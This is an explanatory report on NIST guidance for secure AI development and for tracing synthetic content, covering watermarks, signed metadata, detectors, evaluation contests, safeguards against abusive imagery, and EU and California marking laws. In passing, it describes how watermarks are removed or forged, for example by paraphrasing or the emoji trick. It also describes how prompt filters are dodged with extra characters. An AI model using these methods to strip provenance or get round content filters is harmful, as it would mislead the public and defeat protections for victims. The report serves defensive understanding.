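If a customer finds the flaw after release, the company can use its plan under RV.2.2 to return to an earlier model, and under RV.3.1 it should find the root cause. To do that, it needs a copy of the data it trained on, since the public version may have changed. Yet storing training data for later reference is only a consideration under PS.1.2, and archiving the files and records for each release (PS.3.1) is one of the five low-priority tasks. Storage costs may justify this for the enormous datasets behind a new foundation model, but not for a company with 50,000 short answers.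 The profile would be better if it recommended keeping a copy wherever storage is cheap.

### Comments and adoption

NIST held a workshop on the subject in January 2024. Booth and colleagues released a draft on 29 April, took comments until 2 June and published the final version on 26 July. They thank organisations and individuals for "numerous public comments" but include no change log, so the final version does not show what commenters asked for or which suggestions NIST accepted.

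There is little evidence of adoption. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, a project page last updated on 13 April 2026, gives no figures on how many developers follow the AI profile or whether following it has reduced vulnerabilities in their models. According to the page, NIST knows of no Community Profiles by third parties. That is weak evidence of how widely SP 800-218A is used, because a company can follow it without writing its own profile or telling NIST.

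Any effect would also be hard to measure, because two companies can both say they follow the profile while doing different tasks to different standards. Booth and colleagues say that it is not a checklist, and they describe what to do more than how to do it. They were considering adding short implementation examples to a future version, which would at least make companies' practices easier to compare.

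### The draft of SSDF version 1.2

NIST is revising the SSDF. On 17 December 2025 it released a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), in response to an executive order of June 2025. The draft adds two practices for organisations: continually improving their security processes (PO.6), and making software updates reliable by testing them, releasing them in stages and providing a way to undo them (PS.4). It also rewords two tasks, including RV.1.2, which now covers looking for flaws in the software's default and other common settings as well as in its code.

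Comments on the draft of version 1.2 closed on 30 January 2026. In April, the project page still listed version 1.1 as the final version, and NIST's publication lists from June to 19 November don't include a final version 1.2, so it appears to still be a draft.

If NIST adopts the draft as it stands, most of the AI profile will still apply, because the draft removes none of the tasks the profile builds on. But the two new practices would have no AI-specific advice. This matters most for PS.4, since updating a model can change its answers in ways its developer did not test for. The profile already recommends criteria for returning to an earlier model, but does not cover releasing a new one in stages. The draft also leaves data and weights to the profile, since its version of PS.1 still covers only code. Its reference list does not include SP 800-218A.

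The number PW.3 is also ambiguous. It once referred to checking third-party software, but NIST merged that practice into PW.4 and retired the number. The AI profile reuses the number for data integrity, while the draft of version 1.2 still lists it as retired. A contract that requires "PW.3.1" without naming the document could therefore mean checking data for poisoning or, under the old numbering, telling suppliers about security requirements. Buyers can avoid this ambiguity by citing SP 800-218A by name.

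### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

Two other NIST projects cover parts of AI security that SP 800-218A does not. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risks, to AI. The control overlays for AI systems adapt SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST planned a workshop on both projects for 14 January 2026 and took comments on a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile until 30 January. NIST's publication lists from June to 19 November contain no newer version of IR 8596.

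The Cyber AI Profile is also a Community Profile, but of the Cybersecurity Framework rather than the SSDF, so it does not replace SP 800-218A. In the draft of SSDF version 1.2, Booth and colleagues explain that different parties are typically responsible for the two frameworks. They add that developers follow the SSDF, and the results can help other organisations operate software securely. In the earlier example, the laboratory would use SP 800-218A to protect its model, while the hospital could use the Cyber AI Profile to manage the risks of running the chatbot.

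The SSDF links many of its tasks to controls in SP 800-53, so an organisation that already uses that catalogue can see where the two overlap. The AI profile has no such links for its new tasks on weights and data. The overlays could supply them, but until then a security team has to work out for itself which controls correspond to a task such as PW.3.1.

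## Tracing and detecting synthetic content

SP 800-218A recommends that developers record where a model's training data came from. AI 100-4, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), covers the origins of what models produce. It uses the definition in Executive Order 14110, which describes synthetic content as information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI". That could include a photograph heavily retouched with ordinary software, but NIST concentrates on AI changes large enough to affect how people interpret the result.

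NIST divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. Suppose somebody generates a picture of a flooded hospital, posts it on a social network, and alarms people in the town. The company behind the image generator could have marked the picture at creation, and a reader could check it at consumption. Most of the techniques in AI 100-4 apply at creation or consumption. They include provenance tracking, which records where content came from, and detection, which looks for such records or for traces of AI in the content itself.

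### Visible and invisible watermarks

A watermark is information embedded in the content. People can read a visible one, such as a logo on a picture, without any software. But anyone can crop out a small logo or paste one onto a real photograph.

The simplest invisible watermarks change individual pixels. If a pixel's brightness is 150 on a scale from 0 to 255, nobody will notice a change to 151. A detector given the locations of these pixels can recover a message from whether their values are odd or even. Compressing or resizing the picture can destroy this message, and an attacker can overwrite it. Sturdier methods spread a pattern across the whole picture, for instance by adjusting its frequencies or the random noise from which many image generators start.

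A watermark can change a picture only so much before people notice. Within that limit, a developer can repeat a short message many times so that it survives more damage, or embed a longer message that is easier to lose.

Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular tool produced the content, unless somebody forged it, but a missing watermark proves very little because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually switch off the code that adds it. NIST cites a proof that attackers can remove any image watermark that changes the pixels only slightly, by adding noise and then using AI to clean the picture. The proof does not cover watermarks that shape the whole generation process, but researchers have removed some of those too.

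Developers must also decide who can use the detector. If it is public, attackers can keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. If each developer keeps its detector private, a reader who wants to check a picture may have to use a different service for each image generator.

### A watermark made of word choices

Text is harder to watermark, because changing even one word can change the meaning. One well-known method adds the watermark as the model writes. Before each word, a formula uses the preceding words, and often a secret key, to select part of the vocabulary as a "green list". The software then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a word from that list. (Models choose tokens, which are often parts of words.) A detector can later reconstruct the green lists and count how many of the words are on them.

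Let *T* be the number of words in a text, *G* the number of green ones, and *g* the green share of the vocabulary. Text without the watermark should contain about *gT* green words, so the detector calculates how far *G* is from that number, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

For a text of 200 words with *g* = 0.5, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. If 130 words are green, *z* is 4.2, a score that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. If another model then paraphrases the text and *G* falls to 112, *z* drops to 1.7. About one in twenty ordinary texts would score that high, so a detector that flagged this one would also flag many texts written by people.

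Longer texts are easier to identify. If 56% of the words are still green after paraphrasing, as in this example, *z* passes 4 at about 1,100 words. In experiments that NIST cites, repeated paraphrasing cut detection rates to 20% for texts of about 225 words, but in practical settings paraphrasing made only a slight difference beyond about 400 words.

A user can also remove the watermark by asking the model to insert an emoji throughout its answer and then deleting the emojis. The model chose its words with the emojis in place, so the detector will reconstruct the wrong green lists. Some text cannot carry a watermark because it has only one sensible continuation, such as the answer to "1 + 1 =".

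Watermarks can also be forged. In one experiment, researchers used their own model to write text that detectors attributed to another model's watermark 80% of the time. An attacker can also add an insult to a genuine watermarked answer, and the altered text will still carry the watermark. A high *z* therefore shows that a text favours green words, but not who is responsible for its content.

### Signed metadata

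Metadata is information that accompanies a file, such as the date of a photograph and the programs used to edit it. Anyone can alter ordinary metadata, but a digital signature reveals tampering. The camera or program computes a hash, a short code that depends on the content and its metadata, and signs it with a private key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority shows whose key it is. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a free specification for this process.

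A valid signature shows that the key holder signed this description and that nobody has changed it or the content since, but not that the description is true. If someone photographs a screen displaying the flooded hospital, the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph. Thieves may also extract the key from a camera, or a malicious program may sign a different file from the one its user chose. The most common failure is that social networks often strip metadata from uploaded files, sometimes to protect users' privacy.

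C2PA offers a way to recover a stripped record if the publisher kept a copy in an online repository. A "soft binding" links the content to that copy. It can be an invisible watermark that carries an identifier, or a fingerprint, which is a code that is computed from the content and stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the file. In 2024 the specification allowed soft bindings but named no supported methods. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reported that C2PA's list contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints by September 2026.

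They tested 39 watermark configurations and 35 fingerprint methods for images, audio and video, using openly available models. At a threshold that allows one false match in ten million comparisons, the best image fingerprints recognised 75.5% of altered copies. The best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65%. That threshold may still be too loose for a large service, because each search of a registry of ten million images would produce about one false match.

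Watermark detectors can also produce false matches. The standard detectors for TrustMark, an image watermark, found a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of images that had none. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise verifiers to look for the specific identifier they expect instead of accepting any identifier the detector reports.

NIST had suggested using several techniques together. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tried watermarks and fingerprints on the same attacked images, at least one of the two worked for 69% of the copies, but the history of the rest could not be recovered. The methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed 62% of images so much that their fingerprints no longer matched under ISCC, an open standard that NIST gives as an example. A publisher who uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

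Most of the watermark tests covered everyday processing, such as cropping and compression. Another benchmark, *WARP* (2026), covers deliberate removal and attempts to overwrite one watermark with another. Researchers need common tests of this kind because developers usually choose their own images, settings and competing methods when they evaluate a new watermark.

### Detection without a mark

Much synthetic content has neither a watermark nor a signature. Automated detectors look for other signs, such as shadows that do not match the light, unusual frequencies in an image, or text that is too predictable. Many are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Detectors' scores are statistical estimates and cannot prove where any single item came from.

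Detectors work best on content from the generators they trained on. NIST cites a 2023 paper in which image detectors were right only 61 to 70% of the time on pictures from other generators. Text detectors do little better than chance on short passages, and they more often wrongly flag writing by people who are not native English speakers. Anyone who has a language model's weights can fine-tune it to evade a particular detector.

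Many of an accurate detector's flags can be wrong if synthetic content is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 items are synthetic, it flags 95 of those and 45 of the 900 real ones, so 95 of its 140 flags, or about 68%, are correct. If only 1% of items are synthetic, about 16% of its flags are correct.

When a tenth of the items are synthetic, a detector can wrongly flag only about 0.6% of real items if 95% of its flags are to be right. Some researchers therefore prefer to report how much synthetic content a detector catches at a very low false-alarm rate. Some students have already faced false accusations of cheating because of text detectors.

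NIST also describes human-assisted detection, in which people check uncertain cases or make the final decision with help from a tool. A local journalist might notice that the flooded hospital has the wrong entrance. Without such knowledge, people often do badly. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly distinguished human from AI answers 61 to 100% of the time, depending on the language and subject. Another study that year found that people could not tell human from AI text, and in a 2024 study of images, audio and video, people performed near chance.

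Newer contests try to reproduce the conditions in which detectors fail. For the *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) assembled 108,750 real images and 185,750 synthetic ones from 42 generators. They supplied training images from only 20 generators and held back most of the best generators for later stages. They also degraded half of the validation and test images with up to five successive changes, such as blurring and compression. The challenge drew 511 registrants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

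Gushchin and colleagues scored the entries by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random synthetic image a higher score than a random real one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calculating AUC doesn't require a threshold for flagging an image, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one, and a high AUC does not guarantee few false alarms at that threshold.

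### NIST's own evaluations

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between text generators and detectors. 172 organisations and other entities registered, but only 14 organisations took part, with six generator teams and 11 detector teams. The generators summarised about 25 news articles on a given topic in at most 250 words. The detectors had to tell these summaries from human-written ones without seeing the articles. In the last of three rounds, they examined 1,503 machine-written summaries and 180 human-written ones.

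The results varied widely. In the last round, one detector reached an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 sets of machine-written summaries, including GPT-4's. Another scored 0.008 against one generator, so it almost always rated the human text as more likely to be AI-written than the generator's text. Scores generally improved from round to round, although each round used a different test set.

A detector can also have a high AUC but be badly calibrated. If it gives every human text 0.90 and every AI text 0.95, its AUC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would label every human text as AI-written. Iyer and colleagues therefore also used Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the detector's score and the right answer (0 for human, 1 for AI). The detector in this example would have a Brier score of 0.81 on human texts, where 0 is perfect.

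The pilot shows that good detection is possible for one kind of text, but it doesn't show that accusing people based on a detector's result is safe. The test used only 180 human summaries, so a detector could flag none of them as AI-written and still have a true false-alarm rate of more than 1%. The baseline generators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old now, and the pilot didn't include text that people write with AI help.

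NIST's *GenAI* text challenge for 2026 adds teams of "prompters", who try to make models write both accurate narratives and misleading but believable ones. Detectors must also predict what share of the public would believe each text. NIST is still studying misleading content, although the AI Action Plan told it to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. In October 2026, NIST listed the text challenge and a new one on image watermarks as ongoing, with challenges on generating and detecting images and audio to follow. The only results on the GenAI programme page were from the 2024 pilot.

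### Safeguards against abusive imagery

Labelling a sexual image as fake does little for the person it depicts. AI 100-4 therefore also covers ways to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and intimate images of real people without their consent, and to stop such images from spreading. NIST describes six safeguards and their limits:

- **Filtering training data.** The developers of LAION-5B, a large public dataset, tried to remove harmful images, but some CSAM remained. Even a model trained on clean data may combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults.
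- **Filtering prompts.** Classifiers and lists of banned words can block requests, but users get round them with extra characters or harmless-sounding descriptions.
- **Filtering outputs.** A classifier can block an image before the user sees it. Developers publish little about how they train these classifiers or what they block.
- **Hashing.** Platforms can share hashes of confirmed abusive images and block copies. Exact hashes fail if anyone alters the image. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes but sometimes match innocent images, and AI can reconstruct images from some of them. (AI 100-4 states that hashing "will prevent all harms", evidently with a "not" missing.)
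- **Provenance tracking.** Watermarks and metadata may help investigators separate synthetic images from photographs of real victims. Offenders could also add false AI marks to real CSAM to make an investigation less likely.
- **Testing.** Developers can try to make a model produce abusive images before they release it. But producing CSAM is generally illegal, and US law gave companies no immunity for such tests. Developers could instead test whether a model can produce adult sexual content and realistic children separately, but researchers do not yet know how reliable this is.

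Software can recognise nudity in intimate images of adults, but not whether the person consented. Platforms mostly depend on victims to identify nonconsensual ones, and NIST calls for research into ways to relieve victims of that burden.

### From the draft to the final text

NIST took comments on the April draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) until 2 June 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was among the organisations that responded. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, announced the final version on 20 November, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The final version has no change log, so the influence of any one commenter is hard to trace. Its statement that it reflects public feedback was already in the draft.

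NIST warns in the final text that an invisible watermark may carry information about users without their knowledge. Leaked metadata could enable human rights abuses. For example, a photographer who documents police violence may need to hide where she was. C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only if users opt in, but it cannot force toolmakers to comply.

The final version also adds a separate section on labels. NIST cites research in which people trusted even honest media less when a label marked the provenance information as incomplete or false. It concludes that showing flawed provenance information could be worse than showing none. NIST does not recommend a standard label because there is little agreement on what works.

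NIST shortened the opening discussion of harms in AI 100-4. It removed copyright from the main examples and cut a sentence about the greater harm to people who face discrimination because of gender or race. The change came before President Trump returned to office, so his administration's policies did not cause it. NIST does not appear to have revised or renumbered the document since.

### Use on phones

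NIST added a warning to the final summary that most of the techniques "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices". For signed metadata, this now looks too cautious. In 2025 Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones began attaching C2PA metadata to images edited with AI, and Google's Pixel 10 began signing every photograph from its camera app. Use is not yet widespread, but these two product lines show that phones can attach signed metadata to images.

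The warning has held up better for detectors. In the contest that Gushchin and colleagues organised, an entry from Ant International used two models with 14 billion parameters in total. It needed 78 GB of memory and processed about 2.2 images a second on a data-centre chip. A phone could not run such a system, but could send images to it over the internet. Kazempourradi and colleagues found a subtler problem with watermarks. Differences in colour conversion changed some watermark bits between ARM processors, which most phones use, and the x86 processors common in servers.

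### Marking rules in the EU and California

AI 100-4 is voluntary, but some laws now require the techniques it describes. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers of generative systems must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but that the Act does not prescribe a method or a minimum score. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

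Providers can use watermarks and signed metadata for images, audio and video. Plain text is harder, because metadata is usually lost when someone copies the text into another document. A watermark stays with the copied text, but paraphrasing can remove it. The Act sets no threshold, so regulators and courts may have to decide how much paraphrasing a text watermark must survive.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), as amended in October 2025, applies from 2 August 2026 to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must mark generated images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. The Act does not require any of this for text.

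From 2027, large online platforms in California must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer to embed this data. The duty on platforms could matter more, because much signed metadata disappears when people upload files.
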